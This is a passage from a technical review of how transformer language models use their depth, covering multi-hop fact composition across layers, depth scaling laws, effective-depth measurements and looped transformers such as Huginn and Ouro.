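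Fine-tuning on the stories had a clearer effect. When Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, the answers to longer stories became readable at later layers, especially in the larger models, and the models used much more of their depth to combine information. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories with 11 to 15 hops, longer than any in training. Training only a small set of added weights in the attention sublayers preserved both abilities. Models trained this way still used more layers to combine information in longer stories, but their answers became readable at about the same layer regardless of the number of hops.

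### Readable later, but computed by the same layers

A model can use the same layers on two questions even if the answer becomes readable at different layers. Suppose that, on both an easy and a hard question, layers 20 to 29 each raise the right answer's score relative to its closest rival, whose score starts 2 higher. If each layer adds 1 on the easy question and 0.5 on the hard one, the right answer takes the lead after layer 22 on the easy question and after layer 24 on the hard one.

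This explains how Gupta and colleagues could find that some tokens settle earlier than others while Csordás and colleagues found the same depth score at every level of difficulty. It could also explain the logit lens results for family stories. It can't explain the patching results, because these track when information moves between tokens, not when an answer becomes the top prediction.

### Why extra hops may not use extra layers

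The two-hop circuits are also compatible with a second half that does little composition, because both hops can fit into the first half. Biran and colleagues found that the answer first appeared by about the middle of all six models, at layer 16.9 of 40 in Llama 2 13B and layer 30.7 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. The later layers still have to turn the result into a prediction. In Llama 2 13B, the MLPs first promoted the answer's token most strongly at layer 33 on average.

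The depth score would also miss part of such a circuit, because it measures how a layer's computation at earlier tokens affects later ones. The second hop happens at the last token of the question, where its result can go straight to the output. This hop would add to the score only if later tokens of the answer also used its result.

Erasing a token's vector has a similar limitation, since it shows when the model stops reading from that token but not when it finishes using the information. In the attribution graphs of Lindsey and colleagues, earlier tokens often had important features only in the early layers, while the last token had them throughout the model. Attention can thus move all the numbers in an arithmetic problem to the last token by the middle layers, and later layers can do the calculation there. For Llama 3.1 70B, though, this can't be most of the explanation, because its later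 layers hardly depended on each other even at the same token.

For a third or fourth hop, each fact has to be available in a layer after the one that completes the previous hop. The results of Yao and colleagues suggest that models need far more examples to learn these chains than to learn two-hop ones. Ordinary text may not contain enough of them, particularly if writers usually state the intermediate steps. A model that hasn't learned the longer chain can still guess from associations, using the same layers as before.

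Many of the questions behind the flat depth scores may have been of this kind. Csordás and colleagues chose questions at random, and Llama 3 8B often fails on longer ones. Of the 840 four-hop questions that Liu and colleagues classified for this model, it answered only 275 correctly while also recalling every separate fact. A fairer test of whether extra hops use extra layers would measure depth only on questions that a model answers correctly, after excluding shortcuts as Biran and colleagues did.

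## What does a model gain from more layers?

The number of extra layers a model needs to follow a longer chain of facts depends on where it finds the facts. If they are all in the prompt, a transformer can look them up at many tokens at once, so the number of layers has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of hops in the chain.

Suppose a prompt contains the facts "H leads to I", "G leads to H" and so on up to "A leads to B", and the question of where eight steps from A lead. Each fact has its own token, which can attend to the facts before it. In the first round of lookups, the token for A retrieves the fact about B and combines it with its own, giving the result that two steps from A lead to C. The other tokens do the same, so in the next round the token for A can retrieve a result that already covers two steps.

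| Round of lookups | Known at the token for A | Known at the token for E |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One step leads to B | One step leads to F |
| 1 | Two steps lead to C | Two steps lead to G |
| 2 | Four steps lead to E | Four steps lead to I |
| 3 | Eight steps lead to I | |

Each round doubles the reach, so k hops take about log₂ k rounds. For 8 hops that is three rounds, compared with seven when following one link at a time, and for 1,024 hops it is ten. If a layer can only join two stretches that earlier layers have completed, the longest stretch can at most double from one layer to the next, so no such scheme can be faster.

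A limit that covers every transformer is harder to prove, because a wide layer can avoid separate lookups by gathering much of the prompt at a single token and doing the rest of the work in the MLP. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) shows how much width this takes, even for the simple task of copying 500 tokens. A one-layer transformer needed vectors of at least 128 entries, while a two-layer transformer worked with 16.

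Doubling doesn't work if the facts are stored in the weights. The models that Yao and colleagues trained on invented people had to recall that Jennifer's instructor is Robert, because no token in the question stood for Robert. A model can't look up facts about Robert until it has identified him. This fits the lower bound that Yao and colleagues derived, in which the number of layers grows in proportion to the number of hops. Whether the facts are in the weights or in the problem also matters for the flat depth scores of Csordás and colleagues. If a problem states all its facts, going from four steps to eight might need only one more layer, which would barely raise the score.

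### When one result decides what to look for next

In-context learning, in which a model works out a rule from examples in its prompt, can also benefit from depth. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, compared models with one layer and models with several, and gave both the same total amount of communication between tokens. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of numbers and

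y = θ · x + noise

The hidden vector θ differs from prompt to prompt, so the model has to estimate it from the examples to predict y for a new x. Tokens share information by averaging over the examples, and each average gives one noisy measurement of θ along some direction. If the total is limited to eight measurements, a one-layer model has to make them all at once, while an eight-layer model can choose each one based on the results of the earlier ones.

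Choosing directions based on earlier results doesn't help if θ follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). The remaining uncertainty then depends on which directions the model measures, not on the results, so the model can pick the best eight directions in advance. When Raj and Reddy trained both kinds of model on this task, they reached about the same error.

Their other distribution is structured as a tree with eight levels and 255 branching points, each with its own entry in θ. Every possible θ corresponds to a path from the root to one of 256 leaves. Entries off the path are zero, and the sign of each entry on the path gives the direction of the next turn. A deep model can measure the entry at the root, follow its sign to the next branching point, and measure again there. It finds the whole path in eight measurements, instead of the 255 needed to measure every entry.

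A one-layer model can do better by measuring the sum of all the entries at one level, since only one of them is nonzero. But the sum also includes noise from every entry. At the noise level Raj and Reddy used, this strategy loses the path after about three levels, compared with about six for the step-by-step strategy.

The trained models behaved much as predicted. A one-layer model with MLPs matched the best fixed strategy that Raj and Reddy could compute. A model with one measurement per layer did better, but its error was still higher than that of the step-by-step strategy. To check whether later layers depended on earlier results, they ran an eight-layer model on a prompt from one leaf, recorded the keys that each layer used to choose its measurement, and inserted those keys into a run on another leaf. The error was large when the two paths split early and the insertion began in an early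 layer. Late insertions and insertions from nearby leaves did not cause large errors.

These layers compose, because what each one measures depends on an earlier result. They also refine, because each measurement brings the estimate of θ closer to its final value, and the errors of an ideal estimator average zero at each step, as Greff and colleagues require. So when the data are hierarchical, refining a single estimate can depend on the order of the layers. Raj and Reddy used a simplified form of attention for their main tests, but they report that depth also helped in conventional transformers. They did not study whether ordinary text poses many problems of this kind.

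### What a deep model can represent and what training finds

A transformer may have enough layers for a computation and still fail to learn it. Allen-Zhu trained small models from scratch on prompts that list links between items, like the chain from A to I, and ask for the item k hops away. The models had to answer without writing down intermediate steps. Standard transformers trained on chains of up to eight hops scored close to zero even at four hops.

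A Canon layer, as Allen-Zhu calls it, adds to each token's vector a weighted combination of that vector and the vectors of the three tokens before it. Adding these layers gave the model only about 0.5% more weights but raised its accuracy at eight hops to more than 50%. A Canon layer can replace a previous-token head, which removes the need for one attention layer at most. That is far too little to explain why the models could follow chains two to four times as long.

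Canon layers improved performance by speeding up learning. The models learned one-hop questions first, then two-hop questions, and so on. In some runs, Canon layers barely changed the learning curves for one-hop questions and helped only on longer chains. Putting them in the first block alone gave a small fraction of the benefit. Allen-Zhu stresses that the gain is in efficiency, not capability, since a standard transformer could probably catch up with enough data and training.

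His explanation uses a theory he developed earlier with Li. Suppose an engineer freezes a model that can already answer three-hop questions and trains new layers on top to answer four-hop questions. In practice this training fails, even though the combined network could represent the answer. The frozen layers had to predict only one token, so they may have discarded details that the fourth hop needs, such as which item the question was about. If all the layers train together, errors on four-hop questions can also correct the lower layers.

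This process needs training data that includes easier versions of the problem, and residual connections that carry the correction down through the layers. Veit and colleagues used the short gradient paths through these connections to argue that ResNets don't need long paths. Allen-Zhu argues that the same connections help a network learn deep computations. His experiments with Canon layers support this only indirectly, because they rule out simpler explanations but don't measure how the lower layers change.

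Ordinary pretraining may not provide enough of the easier problems. Allen-Zhu also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text. He gave them the birth years of three people, then told them that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The models could only guess the second group's birth years, although working them out takes just two hops.

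Another of his tasks lets us compare depth with width, the number of entries in each vector. The prompt lists which items depend on which others, and the model has to name everything that a given item depends on, directly or indirectly. The table shows the accuracy of standard transformers on this task with 110 items.

| Layers | Width | All questions | Dependencies one level deep | Dependencies five levels deep |
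|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 12% | 25% | 4% |
| 8 | 768 | 10% | 24% | 3% |
| 12 | 512 | 40% | 56% | 30% |
| 12 | 768 | 53% | 65% | 42% |

The wider eight-layer model has about 50% more weights in its layers than the narrower 12-layer model but is only a quarter as accurate. Extra layers improved accuracy most, in relative terms, on questions with the most levels of dependencies, as the hierarchical account predicts. They also more than doubled accuracy on questions with a single level, so longer chains can't explain the whole gain. All the models trained for the same number of steps, and some of the differences might shrink with more training.

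### Three regimes for ordinary text

Tasks designed to need many steps don't show what depth contributes to predicting ordinary text. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) examines how fast the loss falls as models get deeper, and distinguishes three regimes.

| Regime | What each layer does | What more layers add |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | Computes a new level of abstraction | Levels that a shallower model lacks |
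| Procedural assembly | Takes one step along a smooth path | Shorter steps |
| Ensemble averaging | Makes a noisy attempt at the whole transformation | More attempts to average |

Compositional assembly is the hierarchical account in its strict form, with one level per layer. The other two are forms of refinement.

Liu and colleagues first measured how far each layer turns the residual stream, using the angle between h(l) and h(l+1). Under compositional assembly, they expected simple inputs to stop changing early, and a deeper model to share its early layers with a shallower one and then add new ones. Under either form of refinement, every step should shrink as the number of layers grows.

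In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the stream by nearly 90°. The layers in between turned it by much smaller, fairly even angles, close to an idealised path of 26° per layer. This pattern held for 99.6% of about 2 million tokens. The other 0.4% hardly changed in the middle layers, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of their documents. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. This agrees with the earlier finding that linear maps between a shallow and a deep Qwen model work best between layers at the same relative depth.

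Vectors accumulating in the stream would alone produce part of this pattern. If every layer adds a vector of the same length at right angles to the stream, the stream's length after l layers is proportional to √l, and the next layer turns it by about 1/√l radians. The average over L layers is roughly 2/√L, so doubling the depth would reduce the average angle by 29%. The measured angles fell by about half, which suggests that the layers of deeper models take smaller steps.

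Even the smaller steps can be large, however. To turn the stream by 26°, a contribution at right angles to it must be almost half as long as the stream, and a vector of that size can add many new features. The angles are therefore good evidence that most middle layers change the stream by similar amounts, but weaker evidence that they do similar things.

The angle between the contributions of neighbouring layers helps distinguish the two forms of refinement. On a smooth path, successive steps should point in nearly the same direction, but in Pythia they were closer to perpendicular. Results were broadly similar in the Qwen 2.5 and OPT models, although the last layer in OPT did not turn the residual stream by an unusually large angle.

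### Why averaging gives 1/depth and smooth steps give 1/depth³

Let δ be the distance between the final vector a model produces and the one it should produce. The loss is lowest at the correct vector, where its slope is zero, so a small δ raises the loss in proportion to δ².

In ensemble averaging, each of ℓ layers supplies a share 1/ℓ of the whole transformation, with an error e_i of typical size ε:

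δ = (e_1 + … + e_ℓ) / ℓ

If the errors are independent, their squares add:

δ² ≈ ℓ · ε² / ℓ² = ε² / ℓ

The excess loss is therefore proportional to 1/ℓ. If all the layers made the same error, averaging would not reduce it at all.

In procedural assembly, each layer takes a straight step of length 1/ℓ along a path that curves. By a Taylor expansion like the one for the loss of a ResNet, the gap between the straight step and the curve is proportional to the square of the step, c/ℓ². If the gaps are independent, then

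δ² ≈ ℓ · (c / ℓ²)² = c² / ℓ³

If they all point the same way, they add directly, so δ = ℓ · c/ℓ² = c/ℓ and the excess loss is proportional to 1/ℓ².

These last two results assume that each layer has learned the right direction for its step. A layer that still steps in a slightly wrong direction makes an error proportional to the length of the step, 1/ℓ. With ℓ independent errors, the excess loss is proportional to 1/ℓ, as in averaging.

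The table shows what doubling the depth of a 24-layer model would achieve, and how many layers it would take to reduce the excess loss to a tenth.

| Case | Excess loss | With 48 layers instead of 24 | Layers needed for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, independent errors | 1/ℓ | One half | 240 |
| Smooth path, aligned errors | 1/ℓ² | One quarter | 76 |
| Smooth path, independent errors | 1/ℓ³ | One eighth | 52 |

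These factors apply only to the part of the loss caused by limited depth. If that part contributes 0.10 to a total loss of 2.50, doubling the depth under averaging halves it and lowers the total to 2.45. Compositional assembly has no such general formula. If some text requires 30 dependent steps and each layer can perform one, a 24-layer model will fail on it, but a 48-layer model could succeed.

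### The fit to the Chinchilla models

To find the exponent for real language models, Liu and colleagues used published results for Chinchilla, a study in which DeepMind trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the loss with a separate term for each limit:

L = c_m / m^α + c_ℓ / ℓ^β + c_D / D^γ + L₀

Here m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the loss that would remain in an unlimited model. With 203 data points, the exponent β for depth was 1.2 ± 0.3. Excluding the first and last layers, which behaved differently in the angle measurements, changed β to 1.1 ± 0.2.

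An exponent of 1.2 means that doubling the depth multiplies the depth term by about 0.44. The estimate is six standard errors below 3 and more than two and a half below 2, which is evidence against a smooth path in a well-trained model. The fitted formula differed from the measured loss by 0.4% on average, both on the data used for the fit and on held-out data.

The depth estimate is less secure than this close fit suggests. Liu and colleagues assumed the formula rather than deriving it, and they excluded the 40 points with the highest loss. The wider Chinchilla models also tend to be deeper, with depth growing roughly as m^0.67, so the two terms are hard to separate. When they repeated the fit on 200 random resamples of the data, the depth exponent averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of only 0.02. They don't explain why this spread is so much smaller than the original uncertainty of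 0.3.

If this result is correct, a given number of weights is best used by keeping width proportional to depth, because the width exponent was also close to 1 and the layers contain about 12m²ℓ weights. The number of weights then grows as ℓ³, so both loss terms shrink in inverse proportion to the cube root of the model's size. That exponent of 1/3 is close to the 0.34 that the Chinchilla study itself found for model size.

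### Teachers with smooth and irregular paths

Liu and colleagues also tested the theory on small networks with residual connections and MLPs but no attention. Students with 6 to 48 layers learned to imitate a teacher with 128. The teacher's vectors followed a smooth path when all its layers shared the same weights, but they moved like a random walk when each layer had its own random weights, so the students had no smooth curve to follow.

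Students of the irregular teacher had depth exponents close to 1. Their layers turned the residual stream by small, even angles, and the contributions of neighbouring layers were almost at right angles to each other, as in the language models. Students of the smooth teacher had exponents near 1 early in training that later approached 3. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models probably work mostly by ensemble averaging.

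However, students of the smooth teacher took far longer to train when the teacher's output distributions were sharp, strongly favouring a few outputs. These students' exponents were still near 1 when the experiment ended, and their loss was still falling. A language model also has to learn many sharp distributions, since the next word is often nearly certain. A model that follows a smooth path but has not finished learning it could therefore show the same exponent as one that averages.

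In another experiment, they gave each student layer two MLPs so that it could estimate the midpoint of its step before computing the direction. This raised the exponent to about 4 for the smooth teacher and left it at about 1 for the irregular one. A similar change to a language model could settle the question, because it should improve depth scaling only if the model's layers follow a smooth path.

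None of the teachers had a hierarchy of features, so these experiments don't show what exponent would result from composition. Pure averaging also conflicts with some measurements of real layers. If neighbouring layers attempted the same transformation independently, their contributions should on average point partly in the same direction. Patrawala and colleagues found that they point partly in opposite directions in five model families, and that a layer's output changes when its neighbour's contribution changes. They did not test Pythia.

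### Groups of layers can still form a hierarchy

Liu and colleagues reject only the version of the hierarchical account that gives each layer its own level of abstraction. They accept that layers may form groups with different functions, as in the twelve-layer square detector from the first section. If so, extra layers would enlarge these groups instead of adding new ones.

We can't infer the number of groups from the exponent. Suppose a model has G groups of equal size, each averaging over its own ℓ/G layers. Each group's share of the excess loss is proportional to G/ℓ, so for a fixed G, the sum over all groups is still proportional to 1/ℓ. Inverse scaling is therefore compatible with any fixed number of levels.

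Liu and colleagues looked for such groups by repeating Meng and colleagues' causal tracing on the sentence "The space needle is in downtown Seattle". In Pythia-12B, restoring the stream helped over a range of earlier layers at the subject and over a range of later layers at "downtown". Comparing this with published results for three other models, they found that both ranges grew roughly in proportion to the total number of layers. They take the breadth of each range as a sign of redundancy, but a simpler explanation is that, because of the residual connections, restoring the stream at one layer also restores everything that earlier layers wrote there. The range would therefore be broad even if a single layer had retrieved the fact.

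The evidence for groups in these experiments comes from one test sentence. The experiments could not test five smaller Pythia models, which gave "Seattle" a negligible probability even without noise. Still, Geva and colleagues found three steps of factual recall by blocking attention, and these steps support the same division.

### How pre-norm weakens late layers

If extra layers contribute little, the architecture may be the cause. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) cites *The Curse of Depth* (2025) for the finding that pre-norm makes deep layers pass on their input almost unchanged. The residual connection copies any change in the stream at full strength, but normalisation shrinks the change that a sublayer receives, and shrinks it more as the stream grows. One remedy is to slow this growth. Another is to help later layers compensate for it, as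 Srivastava and Kanan's depth-dependent gains do.

### Why similar states don't mean idle layers

Gahtan and colleagues measured how much the stream changes over a whole model. They define effective depth differently from Hu and colleagues, as

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) · ρ(k))

where ρ(k) is the average CKA similarity between the stream at layers k apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. If the stream at every layer has the same pattern of similarities between texts, D is 1. If the patterns at different layers are unrelated, D equals the number of layers.

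In 16 language models, D ranged from 1.08 to 2.30. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.47 with 32 layers, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 1.34 with 64. Even a model whose layers all write something new would score below 2, so these scores don't show that the models waste nearly all their depth.

Suppose each layer adds a vector of the same typical size that is unrelated to all the others. The stream after layer 2 then contains two of the three contributions present after layer 3, and the CKA between them is 2/3. In general, the CKA between layers i and j is i/j when i is the earlier one. For a three-layer model, ρ(1) is the average of 1/2 and 2/3, or 7/12, and ρ(2) is 1/3. The formula gives

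D = 3 / (1 + 2 · (2/3 · 7/12 + 1/3 · 1/3)) = 3/2

For L layers, the result is 2L/(L + 1), which is always less than 2. So the similarity between residual stream states is a poor measure of how much computation the layers do.

The gap between a model's score and this reference value is the meaningful quantity. Fifteen of the 16 models scored 21–44% below the reference. The exception, Gemma-3-12b, also fell below it once Gahtan and colleagues corrected for tokens with unusually large vectors. Similarity between the contributions explained the gap, while differences in their size did not. A simplified model that included this similarity predicted scores even lower than the measured ones.

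This result is compatible with the near-right angles that Liu and colleagues found between neighbouring contributions, because CKA ignores rotation. Two layers can write along perpendicular directions and still respond to the same differences between texts. If the layers are averaging, they would share information without repeating the same vector. If they form a hierarchy, a later layer could be computing something correlated with the result of an earlier one.

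Training seems to change the overall scale of effective depth very little. Gahtan and colleagues divided effective depth by the number of layers and found nearly the same value in trained models as in models with random weights. The ratio was 0.037 for a trained OLMo-2-7B and 0.036 for an untrained one, and the largest difference in any model was 0.018. The gap to the reference did change in Pythia-1.4B, shrinking from about 44% after 2 billion training tokens to 26% after 300 billion, so this model's states became more distinct during training. In OLMo-2 models, the gap stayed near 40% through 5 trillion tokens.

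### Weakening the residual connection

If copying makes the states similar, weakening the copying should make them more distinct. Gahtan and colleagues tested this by training 12-layer models to predict the next character in Shakespeare's text. They multiplied the stream by a factor γ before adding each sublayer's output, so γ = 1 gives an ordinary transformer. The table shows averages over two or three runs after 5,000 training steps.

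| γ | Effective depth divided by number of layers | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.094 | 3.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.092 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.124 | 3.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.268 | 3.35 |

The ordinary model's high loss is misleading because the model had begun to overfit. Its best loss, after 1,500 steps, was 1.56. The models with γ at 0.5 or below had more distinct states but learned almost nothing about the text, and they never did better than guessing characters by their frequency.

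With a factor of 0.75, the small model still learned, even though each layer applies the factor twice and only about a thousandth of the original embedding's strength remains after 12 layers. This moderate weakening of the residual connection did not increase the model's effective depth, because neighbouring layers still shared most of their content. Weakening it further prevented learning. Larger models might respond differently, especially with a normalisation scheme designed for weaker connections.

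## Can a few reused layers do the work of many?

A 24-layer transformer normally has 24 separate sets of weights. If its layers all repeated one operation, as in the purest form of refinement, a single set applied 24 times should work nearly as well. Looped transformers make it possible to test this, because they run the same block of layers several times with shared weights. If h(t) is the residual stream after t passes through the block, then

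h(t+1) = h(t) + F(h(t))

where F is everything that the block adds in one pass. In an ordinary stack, each layer has its own function. In a loop, F stays the same and only its input changes.

For example, we can compare a model that runs four layers six times with one that has 24 separate layers. A layer of width m has about 12m² weights, so at a width of 2,048 the first model's layers have about 0.2 billion weights and the second's about 1.2 billion. Both models run 24 layers for every token, so they need about the same computation. Looping also doesn't save memory for attention keys and values in standard implementations, which store them separately for each layer on each pass (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026).

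The design goes back to the Universal Transformer (Dehghani and colleagues, 2018). *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) credits it as the first transformer to repeat its layers, with a mechanism for deciding when to stop.

A looped model may do worse than a full stack because the layers need to perform different operations, or because it has too few weights to store the information it needs. For example, the ResNets with shared blocks that Jastrzębski and colleagues trained did worse than an ordinary ResNet-110, but they also had only a third as many weights.

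### Four layers run six times

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) starts by comparing looped and ordinary models on small artificial tasks. A single layer run 12 times added 32 three-digit numbers with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 100% for 12 separate layers. A layer run only once got none of the sums right. Looping matched separate layers on problems that require following 32 links through a sequence of letters.

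They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) and average scores on four groups of tasks.

| Model | Layer runs per token | Perplexity | Closed-book questions | Open-book questions | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, run once | 4 | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 24 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
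| 12 layers, of which the middle 4 run four times | 24 | 7.81 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| 24 separate layers | 24 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

Running four layers six times closed about half of the gap to the 24-layer model on closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from memory rather than from a passage it is given. On math word problems, it closed about three quarters of the gap. On the reasoning primitives, the looped model did better than the 24-layer model.

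The "reasoning primitives" tasks are simpler than their name suggests. In a typical one, the prompt contains the assignments a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b, and the model must output the value of d. The hardest tasks require two lookups, and even a shallow model has enough layers to perform them. The looped model's advantage is therefore evidence that it learned to use information in the prompt more reliably, not that it could follow longer chains.

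### Reasoning gains and stored knowledge

Looping helped least on tasks that required stored facts. Saunshi and colleagues also compared looped and ordinary models at points in training where their perplexity was equal. Both kinds of model did about equally well on closed-book questions, but the looped models did better on open-book questions and math problems.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured storage more directly in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* and found that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, whether looped or not. So a model with 1.4 billion weights could store about 2.8 billion bits, however often it runs its layers. But looping improved performance on tasks that combine several facts.

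Looping can still help with remembered facts despite this limit. In the table, running the four layers six times raised the closed-book score from 1.8 to 6.7 without adding any weights. The extra passes may help a model interpret the question or retrieve what it has stored.

Keeping the first and last layers separate recovered most of the lost knowledge. The third model in the table has half the weights of the 24-layer model and almost the same closed-book score. Its separate layers may matter because they do different work, as in the stages that Lad and colleagues proposed, or because they provide more storage.

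In another experiment, Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed successive four-layer blocks towards having similar weights. The cosine similarity between the blocks' weights reached about 0.98. Perplexity hardly changed, at 7.38, but the score on math problems rose from 29.3 to 36.4, and the closed-book score rose slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5. So a model can have very similar blocks without losing knowledge. Still, when two weight vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.98, the difference between them is a fifth as long as either vector, which is large enough for each block to store its own facts.

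### Reused layers for tables and images

Tabular models provide a test in which stored facts matter little. These transformers predict the missing labels in a table where only some rows are labelled. They usually train on artificial tables, which contain no facts about the world to memorise.

Balef and colleagues trained a small tabular model with six layers, a second with one layer, and a third that ran one layer six times. The looped model did almost as well as the six-layer model, with 0.75 million weights instead of 3.7 million. The one-layer model without looping did clearly worse. Looping did not save training time, since the looped model took 69 hours to train and the six-layer model took 62.

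Balef and colleagues conclude that depth in tabular models serves mainly to repeat a computation. But a looped model trained from scratch shows only that repeating one layer can solve the task, not that an ordinary model's layers are copies of each other. When they swapped layers in six existing tabular models, the models were generally more sensitive to the change than language models are. Skipping an early layer did the most damage, while skipping middle or late layers did little, and repeating certain layers slightly improved two of the models.

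Jacobs and colleagues (2025) addressed this question by rebuilding vision transformers from a few repeated blocks. If a model needs a few different blocks instead of one, that is consistent with the twelve-layer square detector from the first section.

### Which tasks gain from more passes?

A looped model can run more passes on a harder problem without any new weights. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, a model built to do this. It has 3.5 billion weights but only eight layers, with two before the loop, four inside it and two after. With 32 passes, each token goes through 2 + 4·32 + 2 = 132 layers.

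Geiping and colleagues varied the number of passes at random during training so that the model would work with different numbers of passes later. Its accuracy levelled off after fewer passes on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, than on the math problems of GSM8K. This fits the idea that problems with more steps need more passes. But if the model writes out its working on GSM8K, a small improvement per token could also add up over a long answer, much as small errors do in pruned models.

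Saunshi and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of passes, from one to twelve. For both looped and ordinary models, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the total number of layer runs, so each doubling of depth added a roughly constant number of points. They also divided the looped models' gain per doubling by the ordinary models' gain. This ratio was higher for open-book questions and math problems than for closed-book questions, and it reached 1.19 for the reasoning primitives.

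Zhu and colleagues trained their Ouro models to vary the number of passes for each token, up to four. After each pass, a small added component outputs a probability λ of stopping. If λ is 0.2 after the first pass and 0.5 after the second, the probability of having stopped by then is 1 − 0.8·0.5 = 0.6. This exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so with that threshold the model would stop after the second pass. In the last stage of training, the component learns to favour another pass if it would lower the loss by more than about 0.005.

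This rule measures progress by the loss, as Jastrzębski and colleagues' definition of refinement does. Ouro's main training also includes the loss of the prediction after every pass, so the model has to produce a usable prediction each time. Any improvement in the predictions from pass to pass is therefore partly a result of how Zhu and colleagues trained the model.

Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. However, *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) points out that running the looped layers four times multiplies their computation by about four. Compared with the ordinary models they match, Ouro models therefore need less storage but not less computation. The smaller one, for example, applies up to 5.6 billion weights per token, counting repeats, while the ordinary model it matches has 4 billion.

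### Do the passes settle on a fixed point?

If each pass corrects the same estimate, the corrections should shrink until the state stops changing. A state that a pass leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. The second toy network from the first section has one. If x is its score for "square", and y is 1 for a square and 0 for any other shape, each layer computes

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 0.5·y

For a square, the score approaches 1 from any starting value, because the picture supplies y on every pass.

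Huginn also feeds the embedded text into its loop on every pass. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which also needs the data at each step. The loop starts from random numbers, and if it received the text only at the start, its result would depend on that random starting state.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, examined four looped models, mainly on 256 problems from GSM8K. They ran each model for 128 passes and measured how far the state after each layer was from the state after the same layer on the last pass. Huginn, Parcae and an ordinary Llama model converted into a loop settled quickly. Ouro kept drifting. Unlike the other three, it does not receive the text again on each pass.

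A loop can settle even though its layers continue to change the stream. Suppose a feature enters a two-layer loop with the value 3, the first layer adds 2, and the second subtracts 2. The value goes to 5 and back to 3 on every pass, so the loop's output stays the same. Blayney and colleagues found this kind of cycle in the three models that settled, with a different fixed point after each layer.

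One test of what makes a loop stable used small versions of Parcae that multiply the old state by a fixed factor, like the 0.5 in the toy example. Training used eight passes on average and never more than 16. With a factor of 0.25, perplexity stayed steady when the model ran for more than 16 passes, but with a factor of 1, the stream kept growing and perplexity got worse.

The same difference appears in the larger models. Blayney and colleagues cite earlier results in which Huginn performs as well or better when it runs for more than its usual number of passes, while Ouro gets worse. *Solve the Loop* (2026) proposes a model that searches for the fixed point directly, which removes the need to choose a number of passes during training.

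We would expect refinement to settle on a fixed point, but a loop that follows a chain of facts could also stop changing once it reaches the answer. A stable final state may still be wrong. Blayney and colleagues say it is unclear whether settling on a fixed point helps or restricts reasoning.

### Stages that repeat on every pass

Blayney and colleagues also studied what the layers do within a pass by measuring how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens, how well linear probes could identify the right answer, and how accurate the logit lens readings were.

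In most of the models, each pass went through a sequence of stages like that of an ordinary transformer. Ouro's attention changed across its layers much as it does across a full Llama model, then repeated the pattern on the next pass. In the converted Llama, the separate first and last layers kept their original roles, and the loop repeated the middle stages. Huginn's attention pattern did not match that of any ordinary model the researchers knew. They attribute the mismatch to Huginn's normalisation, which rescales the stream at every layer.

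Ouro has no separate layers after the loop to turn its state into a prediction. On later passes, its logit lens readings became less accurate in the early layers and recovered by the end, so a pass doesn't simply move the prediction a little closer to the answer at every layer. Blayney and colleagues interpret the drop as the early layers converting a prediction back into a form that the rest of the loop can use.

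The evidence of refinement between passes is clearer in Huginn, where probes on the model's states became much better at answering science questions over about the first ten passes, then levelled off. A looped model can therefore have different stages within a pass and still improve its representation from one pass to the next.

### Flat and two-speed loops

The loops described so far are flat, meaning every pass runs the same layers. In *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, Han (2026) tested whether a loop works better with two blocks that run at different speeds. A fast block runs at every step, and a slow block runs once every few steps and keeps a summary that the fast block reads.

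In one comparison, the two-speed model reached a loss of 3.9 after 12 steps per token, while a flat model reached 6.6. But the two-speed model had 1,229 million weights and the flat one had 474 million, so Han also trained a flat model with 1,218 million. Its loss stalled at about 7.6 in five runs, compared with 4.18 for the two-speed model. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2,000 and 65.

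The difference in size can't explain such a gap, and the difference in speed may not either. Han describes the two-speed model as a Universal Transformer with several additions. Besides the slow block, these include gates that limit how much each step changes the state, a fixed starting state, and a different way of sending gradients back through the loop. The fast block also receives the encoded text at every step, a technique that made loops more stable in Blayney and colleagues' experiments.

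Also, the larger flat model did worse than the smaller one, which suggests a problem in training rather than a limit on what flat loops can do, especially as Saunshi and colleagues trained flat loops that greatly improved on the same layers run once. Han's two-speed model also did slightly worse than a four-layer transformer of similar size under the same training settings, with a loss of 4.90 compared with the transformer's 4.70. All of these results come from one dataset and measure only text prediction.

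### A loop can also follow a chain

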